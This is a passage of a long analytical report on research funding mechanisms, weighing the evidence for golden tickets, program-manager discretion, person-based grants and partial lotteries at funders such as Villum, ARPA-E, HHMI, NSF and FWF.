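No funder appears to have used a disagreement bonus either. Nesta's *How do we get the most out of scientific research?* describes funding by variance as one of the surprising ideas in research on science funding, but doesn't name anyone who does it. Denmark's Villum Foundation rewards enthusiasm instead of disagreement. Each reviewer can cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that gets one, according to its *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025).

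The law may also limit what a bonus could do at NIH. Buck points out that the statute requiring peer review doesn't specify how to combine the scores, which seems to leave room for a bonus. But according to *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, a majority of the peer reviewers must approve every grant. A proposal with one critic could easily meet that requirement, but one with a single supporter might not, however large its bonus.

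## Should one enthusiastic reviewer be enough?

A golden ticket lets one reviewer get a proposal funded even if the other reviewers dislike it. Unlike a disagreement bonus, it doesn't reward a proposal for drawing harsh criticism. Reviewers normally get one ticket each. Without that limit, many bad proposals would be funded. Funders have used golden tickets since at least 2017, but none appears to have published evidence on whether projects funded only because of them did better than others.

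### The Villum Experiment

The main example is the Villum Experiment, a Danish program for the technical and natural sciences that began in 2017. It offers grants of up to 2 million kroner (about $300,000) for up to two years. According to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, panels that decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that seem "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance."

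Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and applicants generally can't cite their own papers. Three reviewers rate each application independently. According to the Villum Foundation, they belong to a panel of 21 scientists from outside Denmark's research institutions, who never meet or discuss the applications. The foundation ranks the applications by their scores and decisive votes, then checks the CVs of the top applicants.

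The review form in the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment* has separate ratings for originality, potential impact and suitability for the program, meaning that the idea is unlikely to fit a conventional one. It also has an overall score. To cast their one decisive vote, reviewers tick a box and explain why. The foundation tries to honor these votes, but its board has the last word. In the program's early years, the board needed strong arguments to overrule a decisive vote, according to the Villum Foundation's *The significance of an anonymous application*.

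The Villum Foundation doesn't appear to have published how many grants depended on a decisive vote. In 2021, it made 51 grants from almost 400 applications, according to its *Villum Experiment* (2021). With 21 reviewers, at most 21 of those grants could have depended on a decisive vote. In 2018, there were 53 grants and 53 reviewers, according to Aarhus University's *Experiments worth millions*, so all of the grants could have.

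Science|Business' *US National Science Foundation looks to shake up funding* (2023) reports that a "sizable proportion" of the grants would not have won under a consensus system, but gives no figure. Even an exact figure wouldn't isolate the effect of the decisive vote, because the program also hides applicants' names, skips the panel discussion and gives credit for being unconventional, any of which could change who wins.

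### What the Aarhus evaluation found

The foundation paid researchers at Aarhus University to evaluate the program. They aimed partly to find out whether the program produces more original research than conventional funding, according to the university's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*. The foundation expected results in 2024, but the published findings are mostly about other questions.

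In *Fun and less fun funding*, Kjær and Høg (2023) draw on interviews with 24 grant winners, who described ordinary funding as conservative and controlling and said the Villum grants gave them more freedom to be creative. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* concludes from these interviews that the program generally succeeds in promoting risky, novel research.

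That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. People who have just received money for an unusual idea are likely to approve of the program that paid for it, and the interviews can't show whether their research was more novel than it would otherwise have been. The winners may also have enjoyed their freedom because the grants came with few conditions, and a funder could offer that freedom no matter how it selected projects.

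A second study, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025), covers 2,041 applications from 2017 to 2021. Success rates differed slightly between women and men, mainly in the life sciences, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences such as field and experience. The abstract describes funding as depending only on the ranked scores, which doesn't match the foundation's account of the decisive vote.

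### Other funders

Germany's Volkswagen Foundation is the other current user, according to Feliciani's *Wildcard in the review panel* (2026). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has been planning a trial since at least 2022. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads its technology directorate, told Science|Business that consensus panels sometimes produce "a certain regression to the mean." NSF staff could already fund lower-ranked proposals, and the ticket would give reviewers a similar power.

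The NSF trial has begun, according to the White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), which recommends golden tickets for other agencies too. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the White House also told science agencies, on the day the report came out, to plan new funding mechanisms within 90 days. But NSF is running its trial privately with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and may never publish the results, according to *Experimenting with NIH Funding*.

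The White House says that golden tickets tend to attract better reviewers because they give each reviewer real power. This is plausible, but its report offers no evidence.

### One yes or five

In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two kinds of organization. In what they called a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one member approves it. In a hierarchy, every member in turn has to approve it. A polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does.

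Suppose five reviewers vote independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a bad project. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

The table compares a bad project with two kinds of good project. Each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of approving a project with obvious merit, but only a 20 percent chance of approving one whose merit is hard to see.

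| Yes votes needed out of five | Bad project passes | Good project with hidden merit passes | Good project with obvious merit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 67% | 99% |
| Three | 0.9% | 6% | 68% |
| Five | 0.001% | 0.03% | 8% |

If reviewers tend to be fooled by the same things, fewer bad projects will pass when one vote is enough, because several reviewers will mistakenly vote for the same project. But a bad project's chance of passing can't go below 10 percent, the chance that a single reviewer mistakenly votes for it.

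Accepting every proposal that gets at least one yes vote greatly improves the chances of those with hidden merit, but bad proposals are far more common. If 10 of 1,000 proposals have hidden merit and the other 990 are bad, about 412 will get at least one yes vote, and only about seven of those will be good.

A funder with money for 50 projects would still have to choose among the 412. If it chose at random, it would find 0.8 good projects on average, compared with about 1.7 if it funded the proposals with the most yes votes first. So even when four out of five reviewers miss a good project, counting votes works better than treating one yes as enough. A champion rule can do better only if the champion knows something that an ordinary yes vote doesn't convey.

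### What rationing changes

A golden ticket can be more informative than a yes vote because reviewers have to save it for their favorite. In the 2021 Villum round, 21 reviewers had to produce about 1,200 ratings, or about 57 each. A reviewer who wrongly approved 10 percent of bad proposals could approve five or six of them, but could give a ticket to only one.

Rationing also limits how many bad proposals can pass. If all 400 proposals were bad and any of a proposal's three reviewers could approve it, about 108 would pass, compared with at most 21 if each reviewer had one ticket. That limit rises with the number of reviewers, though, unless the funder rations tickets some other way.

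However, the optimizer's curse applies to a reviewer's favorite too. If all 57 proposals were equally good, the one that looked best would seem better than it was by about 2.3 standard errors. Reviewers should therefore use a ticket on a proposal only if they have more reason to be confident in it than its ranking first in their pile.

Many tickets may also go to proposals that would win without them, because one very high score can raise an average of three scores considerably. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers' scores for the same proposal have a correlation of 0.25, and each reviewer gives their ticket to the proposal they scored highest. If the top 13 percent of proposals by average score win anyway, as in a competition like Villum's, only about five of the 21 tickets would go to proposals that would otherwise lose.

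Reviewers could rescue more proposals by saving their tickets for those they expect others to dislike, but at Villum they have to guess which those are. Feliciani suggests funders could let reviewers use their tickets during or after a panel discussion, when they know what their colleagues think. Fewer tickets would be wasted, but a reviewer might back down after hearing everyone else criticize a proposal. That could be a mistake or a sensible response to a flaw they had missed.

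### When a mistaken yes does harm

The Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a more general problem in 2016, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people want the same thing, and any of them can take an action that affects everyone. Each decides independently whether the action would do more good than harm. The action will happen even if only the most optimistic person favors it, so it will happen too often, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

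This can happen even when everyone is unselfish and careful. One solution Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose is for each person to remember that their decision matters only if everyone else has decided not to act. The partners in the venture capital model described earlier reason this way.

The curse is a small problem for most research grants, because a failed project rarely costs more than the money spent on it, which at Villum is at most 2 million kroner.

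A mistaken approval is more serious when the project could harm people who had no say in it, such as an experiment that could make a virus more contagious. Rejection by one funder may not prevent the experiment, because the scientist can apply to another. If five funders each use three reviewers and let any one of them approve a project, any of 15 people can approve it. Even if each has only a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 14 percent. A funder that uses golden tickets can address this with a separate safety review that a ticket can't override.

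### A new rule changes how people vote

All these calculations assume that reviewers vote the same way whatever the rule. Piezunka and Schilke tested this assumption in ten experiments in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*. In the first, 140 business students played partners in a venture capital firm and voted on nine startups. The profiles came from real companies, with identifying details changed. Four had grown steadily and five had failed, but the students didn't know which.

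The students voted in teams of three to five, without discussing the startups. A team gained two points for investing in a success and lost one for investing in a failure. The researchers randomly assigned some teams a rule that one yes vote was enough to invest, and others a rule that required at least two.

Students who knew their single vote could commit the whole team were more careful. They voted for 2.86 of the nine startups on average, while students in the other teams voted for 3.89. A difference that large is unlikely to arise by chance.

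This caution partly offsets the effect of an easier rule. Suppose a team has five members who vote independently, and each startup is equally likely to get a yes. At the voting rates in the experiment, the team would invest in 72 percent of startups when it needs two votes. Requiring only one vote would raise this to 94 percent if members voted the same way as before. Because they vote more cautiously, it rises only to 85 percent, so their caution cancels about 40 percent of the expected increase.

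A funder might welcome this caution, since it makes a lone yes vote more meaningful. But it also means the funder can't work out a new rule's effect by applying it to old votes. Fitzgerald and Ray compared startups favored by the highest score with those favored by the average, but the judges might have scored differently if they had known that one high score would be enough.

The result may not carry over fully to golden tickets. The students could vote yes as often as they liked, but a reviewer with one ticket can use it on only one proposal. Reviewers might also change their ordinary scores. After using a ticket on a favorite, they could mark its rivals more harshly, or stop giving high scores to other risky proposals because they feel they have already supported one.

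### Favoritism

A golden ticket gives a reviewer an obvious opportunity to help a friend. Under the mean rule, a dishonest reviewer can raise a friend's average, but the other reviewers' ratings still count. With a ticket, the reviewer can decide the outcome alone.

Villum's anonymous applications and foreign reviewers make favoritism harder, and reviewers must report whether they could identify the applicant or host institution. But a dishonest reviewer can deny it, and a reviewer in a small specialty may recognize the applicant from the idea. The final CV check wouldn't catch favoritism because it only assesses whether applicants have relevant expertise. Everyone who reached that stage in the rounds before 2025 passed.

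Anonymity also doesn't stop a reviewer from favoring a method or theory rather than a person. Someone who has spent a career on one technique may sincerely think the proposal using it is the best. Feliciani suggests asking the reviewer to explain in writing why the proposal deserves funding and why the other reviewers might turn it down. The second explanation could be especially useful, because a reviewer who can explain and answer the likely objections probably understands the proposal better than one who can only praise it.

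Underusing tickets could be as much of a problem as misusing them. Feliciani warns that reviewers may not want to risk their reputations by backing a project alone. This should matter less at Villum because the reviewers never meet. A panel that meets in person could let members submit their tickets privately to the funder's staff.

### Why it takes so long to find out

Few projects win only because of a ticket, so a funder can't learn quickly whether such projects do better. To detect a rise in the rate of exceptional results from 5 to 10 percent, a study needs about 430 ticket-funded projects and as many ordinary ones, as calculated earlier. If five tickets a year go to proposals that would otherwise have been rejected, a program the size of Villum's would need 86 years to fund that many. Even if all 21 tickets a year did, it would need more than 20 years, and the funder would then have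 to wait for the last projects to produce results.

The White House suggests that NIH could randomly choose which of its review panels use golden tickets, then compare the novelty and citations of projects funded by panels with and without them. NIH would first have to deal with the rule that a majority of reviewers must approve every grant. The comparison would have very little statistical power if it included every funded project. If tickets changed one grant in ten and doubled the success rate of those grants from 5 to 10 percent, the panel's overall rate would rise only from 5 to 5.5 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 31,000 grants in each group.

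It would be more efficient to study only the proposals whose funding depends on a ticket. The funder could work out which proposals would win on their scores alone, then honor a random half of the tickets that would change the outcome. Comparing the projects funded by ticket with those that would otherwise have been funded would show whether the champions' picks were better than those selected by average score. Several funders could pool their results. However, reviewers may take their tickets less seriously if they know that half won't count.

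NSF planned to save time by testing golden tickets on research close to the market, where success or failure should be visible fairly soon. Gianchandani said a trial in basic research might take 15 to 20 years. But a reviewer who can spot a promising product may be no better than anyone else at spotting a promising theory, so a good result in research close to the market would be limited evidence that golden tickets work in basic research.

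Funders such as Villum could already publish how many winning applications in each round had a decisive vote, and how many of those would have missed the funding line without it. If the second number is close to zero, it won't matter much whether the reviewers who cast those votes were right.

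## Do program managers and person-based grants back bolder work?

Program directors at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, fund many projects that ranking by average score would reject, especially if at least one reviewer is enthusiastic. Biologists with long, flexible support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute have written more papers that were highly cited than similar scientists with ordinary grants. But it isn't clear that ARPA-E's choices turn out better, or how much of the Howard Hughes result comes from picking exceptional people. Staff may also make little use of their discretion. For 16 years, NSF staff could fund risky projects without outside review, but they spent only a small part of what the rules permitted.

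### How ARPA-E's directors choose

ARPA-E hires technical experts as program directors, usually for three years. Each director designs a program around a technical problem, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and invites proposals. Outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and applicants can reply to the reviews. The director then recommends which ones to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

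Directors at ARPA-E see reviewers' scores but don't have to follow them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares their choices with the ones they would have made by average score alone, using 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Each proposal had three reviews on average, and ARPA-E chose 31 percent of the proposals.

If a program funded nine proposals, Goldstein and Kearney set its cutoff at the ninth-highest mean score. Of the 165 projects that had finished, 55 percent had scored below their program's cutoff and would not have been funded if proposals had been chosen by mean score. If the directors had ignored the scores, about 69 percent would have fallen below the cutoff.

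Directors tended to favor proposals that divided the reviewers. Among proposals in the same program with the same mean score, the chance of selection was 14 percentage points higher for each extra point of standard deviation, which is roughly the difference between scores of 4, 4 and 4 and scores of 5, 4 and 3. A typical difference between proposals in reviewer disagreement mattered about a third as much as a typical difference in mean score. For the scientists in the experiment by Carson and colleagues, it mattered about a tenth as much.

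However, this result was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. The evidence that directors looked for a champion is stronger. When the researchers considered the highest and lowest scores together, an extra point on the highest raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while the lowest made no clear difference. The directors were willing to overlook a critic if another reviewer was enthusiastic, but they apparently didn't reward disagreement for its own sake, as a disagreement bonus does.

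These are correlations, and directors may have had other reasons for their choices. Several told the researchers that they ignored the scores and read the comments. Some gave less weight to reviewers who were assessing proposals far from their own field or who marked everyone harshly. Directors also wanted a variety of approaches. The battery program funded new materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that didn't use lithium. A director who sees every proposal can spread money across different approaches, as Kitcher's argument about the division of labor recommends, which isn't possible when proposals are simply ranked by mean score.

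Goldstein and Kearney also counted how often 15 particular words appeared in the reviews. A proposal that one of three reviewers called "creative" was about 13 percentage points more likely to be selected than others with the same mean rating. But the word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, and with 15 words to test, there is about a one-in-eight chance that at least one would show a link this strong by luck. Reviewers used "novel" and "innovative" much more often, but neither word clearly predicted selection once the researchers adjusted for the mean rating. The study is therefore better evidence that directors back contested work than that they back novel work.

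### Did the bolder choices pay off?

Projects from below the line did about as well as the others in the short term. The table compares them after adjusting for program, grant size and organization type. "Market engagement" includes private funding, a new company and a commercial product.

| Outcome by the end of 2015 or early 2016 | All finished projects | Difference for projects below the line, in percentage points | Margin of error |
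|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true effect could be a large loss or a large gain. When Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead, however, projects from below the line were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. That may be chance, since it was one of 15 such comparisons, or the lone critics may sometimes have been right.

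A bigger problem is that ARPA-E directors turned down higher-scoring proposals to make room for low-scoring ones, and the study has no data on how the rejected proposals would have done. The study compares two groups of projects that the directors chose. Directors also manage the projects they choose, so their help may have made up for weaknesses that the reviewers had correctly spotted.

The follow-up was also short. Even the oldest projects had started only six years earlier, and ARPA-E's goal of transforming the energy system could take decades. If one project in a hundred eventually accounts for most of the benefit, a sample of 165 will contain only one or two such projects.

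Kearney is an investor with The Engine Ventures, which backs some companies ARPA-E has funded, an interest disclosed in the paper. This is a reason to rely more on the paper's figures than on its conclusion that the agency got more creative ideas "without any tradeoff" in short-term results.

### Funding people instead of projects

Sometimes no way of combining scores would help. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but unanimously dismissed the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop that project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, at the risk of losing the grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting work. Neither a disagreement bonus nor a golden ticket would have helped this project, because no reviewer supported it.

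*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examines the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US nonprofit that says it funds "people, not projects." The institute typically supports its investigators for five years and deliberately leaves them free to change direction whenever they like. The first review is lenient, and anyone who fails a review gets two more years of money to wind down. NIH's standard grants, by contrast, last three to five years and pay for a specific project.

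The researchers followed 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. For comparison, they used 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields and mostly relied on NIH. To make the groups more alike, they estimated each scientist's probability of appointment, p, from characteristics such as career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. They then weighted each prize winner by:

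weight = p / (1 − p)

A prize winner with a 50 percent chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, while one with a 10 percent chance gets about 0.11. The comparison group therefore consists mostly of people who resembled Howard Hughes investigators. The researchers left out 49 scientists who had no good counterpart in the other group. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

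Appointment was associated with 39 percent more papers, 55 percent more papers in the most-cited 5 percent, and 97 percent more in the most-cited 1 percent. The investigators also took up newer topics and moved further from their earlier work. The two groups' output didn't diverge until four or five years after the appointments, by which time many ordinary grants would already have ended.

The investigators also published 35 percent more "flops," meaning papers that did worse than the least-cited paper from before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier research. But the investigators published 39 percent more papers overall, so they should have more flops even if they took no extra risks. The two percentages come from somewhat different methods and aren't exactly comparable, but they give little reason to think that a larger share of the investigators' papers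 flopped.

### Was it the people or the freedom?

The weighting can only adjust for what the researchers could measure. The institute's panel also read about the nominees' plans, and may have recognized people who were about to do something new. Nominees who became investigators were already unusually productive just before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the runners-up, who would have been a better comparison group, and they concede that they can't rule out that the panel was good at finding future pioneers.

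Even if the support caused the difference, it combined money, time, freedom, feedback and prestige. Per dollar, the investigators published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The extra money could therefore explain the extra papers, although it less easily explains why the increase was largest for top papers. To test whether freedom matters, a funder could randomly assign finalists to two groups and give both the same funding for the same number of years, but let only one group change projects without permission.

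Funding people doesn't get rid of committees either. A panel still chose the investigators, and it looked for a major paper they had written without their mentors. That favors scientists who have already succeeded. At the European Research Council, applicants with a record of unusually novel papers did worse than comparable applicants. A scientist with a bold idea and a thin record might do better with a funder that judges the idea.

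### Discretion that staff didn't use

From 1990 to 2006, NSF's program officers could make Small Grants for Exploratory Research without consulting outside reviewers. Applicants sent a proposal of a few pages, usually after talking to an officer. NSF made 4,972 of these grants, worth $284 million in total (Wagner and Alexander, 2013, *Evaluating transformative research programmes*). Officers could spend up to 5 percent of their budgets this way, but a 2001 review found the grants took up only about 0.6 percent of NSF's operating budget.

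Some of the grants went to ideas that a panel might well have rejected. One grant supported early work on detecting DNA with tiny pores, before any refereed paper had proposed using such pores for sequencing. A quarter of the grantees surveyed said an extremely important reason for applying was that a panel would find their idea too risky, new, controversial or contrary to accepted views.

Wagner and Alexander credit more than 10 percent of the projects with transformative results, but they had no comparison group and relied on citations, interviews and grantees' accounts of their own work. They also argue that so many successes mean the officers were still too cautious. That doesn't follow, because the officers may have chosen well, or the evaluators may have set a low bar for "transformative." The unspent money is better evidence of caution.

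The grants seem to have worked as cheap pilot projects. Of the grantees known to have followed up with a regular NSF proposal, 73 percent won funding, compared with roughly a quarter of ordinary applicants in 2005. People whose pilots failed probably didn't apply, so the grants may not have caused all of this difference. But we would expect such a difference if reviewers who doubt an untested idea change their minds when they see results.

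Officers held back partly because each grant came out of their existing program budgets, leaving less money for proposals that reviewers had endorsed, Seiken reports in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. An officer who skipped peer review also had nobody to share the blame if the project failed. The Good Science Project, which writes about research funding, cites a 2014 report in *Science* that many officers were uncomfortable without outside reviewers. By then NSF had replaced the program with a similar one called EAGER, and officers were spending only a fifth of what some senior officials wanted. In 2021, they made fewer EAGER grants than in any year since the program's full launch.

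ARPA-E's directors face different incentives. They must decide on every proposal and can draw on reviews to do so. Because they leave after a few years, they don't need to build a record of safe decisions. Their agency also tells them to take risks.

### The argument for individual judgment

Open Philanthropy, a large US funder now called Coefficient Giving, defended "hits-based giving" in a 2016 essay. It treated a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as equal to preventing 500 for certain, and suggested that a few enormous successes may account for most of what philanthropy achieves. By this reasoning, a funder should accept that most of its grants could fail.

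According to the essay, such a funder should also let as few people as possible make each decision. Someone who has studied a subject for years may see promise in an idea for reasons that are hard to explain to a committee. A compromise among many people leaves those reasons out, so it is usually defensible but seldom extraordinary. Open Philanthropy therefore aimed to let the best-informed staff member decide, and to support strong leaders with few conditions. It would still consult experts and consider it a bad sign if none of them agreed.

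Outsiders can't distinguish a specialist who has good reasons but can't explain them from one who is overconfident. The essay accepts that its approach carries a real risk of being "overconfident and underinformed," but its historical examples can't settle how large that risk is. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for research that led to the contraceptive pill, but these successes don't show how many similar bets failed. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that there may have been such failures.

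Coefficient Giving's current account, *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. It says the funder's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to prefer safer grants. This is the same concern as the optimizer's curse. *Hits-Based Giving* also describes disappointments, such as malaria research that hasn't yet saved lives. Staff now forecast each grant's chance of success and track the results, which over time could show whose judgment deserves trust.

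### Favoritism and accountability

An individual's judgment depends on whom they know. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2016 essay, described living with friends interested in effective giving, and said that some program officers were friends with many of the people best suited to be their advisors and grantees. Karnofsky argued that excluding friends would mean losing some of the best ideas. Open Philanthropy's safeguards included disclosing relationships to decision-makers and consulting staff without such ties. But in 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with, which made the safeguards harder for outsiders to check.

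Similar problems can arise at public agencies. Since most of NSF's exploratory grants began with a conversation with a program officer, researchers who already knew one probably had an advantage. Panel members have favorites too, but they have to persuade their colleagues or hope that their own high score is enough.

ARPA-E has some safeguards on its program directors' discretion. If a director has a conflict of interest, another director handles the proposal. Outside reviews also leave a record that makes a director's unusual choices visible. An agency could go further by publishing how often each director departs from the reviewers' ranking and how those projects turn out.

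### Political direction in the United States

Whoever controls a public agency can also control how its staff use their discretion. Until 2025, political appointees had little official role in choosing research grants. According to the American Institute of Physics, career officials at NSF made the recommendation and usually the final decision, and only one of NIH's 26 institute and center directors was a political appointee.

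President Trump changed this with an executive order in August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025). Senior appointees must now use their "independent judgment" on grants and may not routinely defer to peer reviewers. Where applicable, grants must advance the president's policy priorities. The order also calls for some grants with the potential for long-term breakthroughs, but the ARPA-E study doesn't show that appointees would be good at finding them. ARPA-E's directors were experts in the technologies they chose among, and the order doesn't require appointees to have such expertise.

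In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed rules that would give appointees approval power over grants and let agencies cancel active ones whenever their priorities changed. NSF planned to adopt similar rules but dropped the plan in November, at least for now, according to van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. A temporary spending law is blocking the budget office's rules, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), so the block may not last. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that the White House and its cost-cutting team, DOGE, have already picked out existing NSF grants to end.

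NSF is giving researchers and its own staff more room for unusual work. In September 2026, its acting head announced more grants of five years or longer, more short, fast grants modeled on EAGER, and the golden tickets discussed earlier (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). According to Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, NSF had already raised the limit for an EAGER grant to $400,000 and cut the minimum number of outside reviewers for ordinary proposals from three to two. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, dropping from three reviewers to two lowers the reliability of the average from 0.5 to 0.4, which gives program officers more reason to use their own judgment.

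Program officers may be reluctant to back bolder work. The 2025 order also tells appointees to review grants every year and to hold the officials who selected them accountable. Officers seldom used their freedom to back such work when the main risk was a colleague's disapproval, and they may use it even less if a failed project could count against them in a political review.

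## Do funding lotteries help unconventional research?

A funder that trusts neither the average score nor a program manager to choose between close proposals can use a partial lottery. Experts first screen the proposals, and the funder then picks winners at random from those that pass. This can help an unconventional proposal that would have narrowly missed the funding line, but not one that reviewers reject during screening. So far, there is no good evidence that a lottery leads funders to support more novel research.

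### Two kinds of draw

In one of the two forms of funding lottery that Davies and Ingram describe in *Sceptics and champions*, every proposal above a quality bar enters the draw. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, uses this form for its small grants, and about 60 percent of applicants reach the draw, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

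In the other form of lottery, the funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest. The University of Leeds tried this with an internal fund for improving its research culture. Of 26 new applications, reviewers accepted six and rejected 14. The other six went into a draw, but the remaining money covered only one, so chance decided one of the seven grants.

The argument for both forms is that luck already decides much of the order near the funding line. In a draw, small differences in score no longer matter. If a funder drew among all proposals averaging at least 7.0, the earlier proposal with scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 3 would have the same chance as one with five 9s. But the proposal with four 3s and a 9 wouldn't enter the draw.

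### How low does the bar have to be?

A lottery's effect on unconventional work depends mostly on the minimum score the funder sets for entry. In the earlier competition, unfamiliar proposals were as good as familiar ones but seldom scored highly, because they were harder to judge. If the funder can support about 7 percent of all the proposals, it can either accept everything that scores at least 6 or set a lower minimum and draw lots among the proposals that meet it.

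| Bar | Familiar proposals that pass | Unfamiliar proposals that pass | Unfamiliar share of winners | Average quality of winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no draw needed) | 13% | 1.3% | 9% | 6.4 |
| 5.5 | 29% | 13% | 31% | 6.0 |
| 4.85 (60% of all proposals pass) | 57% | 63% | 53% | 5.4 |

With a bar as low as the British Academy's, unfamiliar proposals would win about half the grants. But the winners would be only slightly better than the average proposal, which has a quality of 5. A funder that cares most about a few exceptional successes might accept that, although a draw isn't designed to find those either.

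The example also assumes that reviewers expect as much from unfamiliar ideas as from familiar ones. If they expected a 4 instead of a 5 from unfamiliar proposals, only about 3 percent of those proposals would pass even the lowest bar in the table. If that lower expectation is a prejudice, the draw can't correct it.

### How 1000 Ideas chooses

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) launched its 1000 Ideas program in 2019 for "radically new and daring or original research ideas." Grants are typically around €150,000 for up to two years. Like the Villum Experiment, the program hides applicants' names from reviewers. It funded 107 of 1,135 applications between 2020 and 2025, according to *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which FWF commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis.

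Two members of FWF's scientific board first score each application from 1 to 5. If the mean is about 4 or higher, two members of an international jury review it. Other applications get a jury review only if a member volunteers. This includes applications whose two scores differ by more than two points, which FWF puts in a separate group. In one recent call with about 220 applications, 50 to 60 were in the top group and about 10 had split scores.

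The jury then meets to discuss a shortlist. It recommends some proposals for immediate funding and lists others as worthy of funding. FWF uses sealed letters to draw winners from that list, about as many as the jury recommended for immediate funding. It doesn't tell winners whether the jury or the draw chose them.

Much of the selection therefore still depends on the mean score. An application with scores of 5 and 2 averages 3.5, so it may never reach the draw, even though one of its two reviewers gave it the top score.

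### What did the draw change?

Vingre and colleagues report that the draw made funding depend less on applicants' past citations and more on the novelty of their past research. Their models used up to 792 observations. Applicants whose earlier papers cited a more diverse mix of fields, by one standard deviation, were 10.5 percentage points more likely to win in the draw and 2 points less likely outside it. Applicants with one standard deviation more past citations were 16 points less likely to win in the draw, while citations made almost no difference outside it.

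However, a fair draw gives every proposal in it the same chance, so the winners' records can differ from the losers' only by luck or because of how the researchers assembled the data. For example, they kept only each winner's first successful application but kept repeated unsuccessful ones, so someone who lost several times could count several times. The evaluation calls these results indicative because few applications reached the draw. The claim about citations is especially weak, because if citations hardly mattered outside the draw, there was little reliance on them for the draw to reduce.

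Outside the draw, applicants with more interdisciplinary records did slightly worse, even though FWF had asked for radical ideas and reviewers couldn't see who had applied. This result may be more informative than the one from the draw, since it is a hint that the screening still favored familiar work. But the comparison leaves out the proposals that the jury liked enough to put in the draw, and it measures applicants' past papers, not their proposals.

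Applicants' own descriptions also don't suggest that the draw selected bolder projects than the jury did. In a survey, 57 percent of applicants the jury chose for immediate funding strongly agreed that their idea was risky, with a significant chance of failure, compared with 46 percent of those in the draw and 40 percent of those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the difference between them could be chance.

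After adjustment for field, year and other factors, citations varied more among 1000 Ideas winners (standard deviation 3.01) than among winners of FWF's standard grants (2.45). Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* concludes that the program seems to select for "productive uncertainty." But there was a similar gap between unsuccessful applicants to 1000 Ideas (2.97) and unsuccessful applicants for standard grants (2.52), so the program probably attracts researchers whose citations vary widely.

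Vingre says around a quarter of awardees reported failing to achieve their original objectives. The full evaluation puts the figure at 12 out of 56, or 21 percent, but 25 of the 56 were still working on their projects. Of the 31 who gave a definite answer, 39 percent reported a failure, such as a hypothesis that the data didn't support. This suggests that the program funded many risky projects, but not that it did so because of the draw.

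### The draw, anonymity or the call?

FWF combined the draw with hidden names, small grants and an explicit invitation to fail, so comparing 1000 Ideas with standard grants can't separate the effects of these features. But the survey suggests that the invitation mattered a great deal. Among awardees, 48 percent said that the call had prompted an entirely new idea, as did 44 percent of unsuccessful applicants. Similar shares of the two groups, 86 and 84 percent, strongly agreed that their project was novel or unconventional. By their own account, then, most applicants already had unconventional ideas before selection.

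Only 16 percent of awardees said that knowing about the draw had influenced their decision to apply, compared with 23 percent for anonymity. Some hadn't known there would be a draw. All the postdoctoral researchers whom the evaluators interviewed thought anonymity had helped them, but it wasn't always complete. One reviewer said that only seven other people could do the same kind of work, and that they had guessed an applicant's identity correctly once and wrongly once.

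The winners' later papers became more interdisciplinary. After the decision, the diversity of the fields they cited rose by about a sixth of a standard deviation more than it did for unsuccessful applicants. Their papers showed no clear gain in citations or in how much their text differed from earlier work. These results are evidence about the effect of winning a grant, not the effect of choosing winners by lottery.

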